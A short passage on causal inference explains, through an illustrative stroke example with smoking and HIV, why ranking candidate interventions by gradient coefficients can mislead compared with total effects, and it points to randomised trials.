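Choosing an intervention has the strictest requirements, and they must be met separately for each candidate feature. In the stroke example with the unmeasured trait, smoking has a larger coefficient than HIV (6 versus 3) but a slightly smaller total effect (2.6 versus 3). Ranking features by their entries in one gradient could therefore lead us to choose the wrong intervention, even after we put the entries into comparable units. A randomised trial of the leading candidates, where possible, can measure their effects without relying on the causal diagram.
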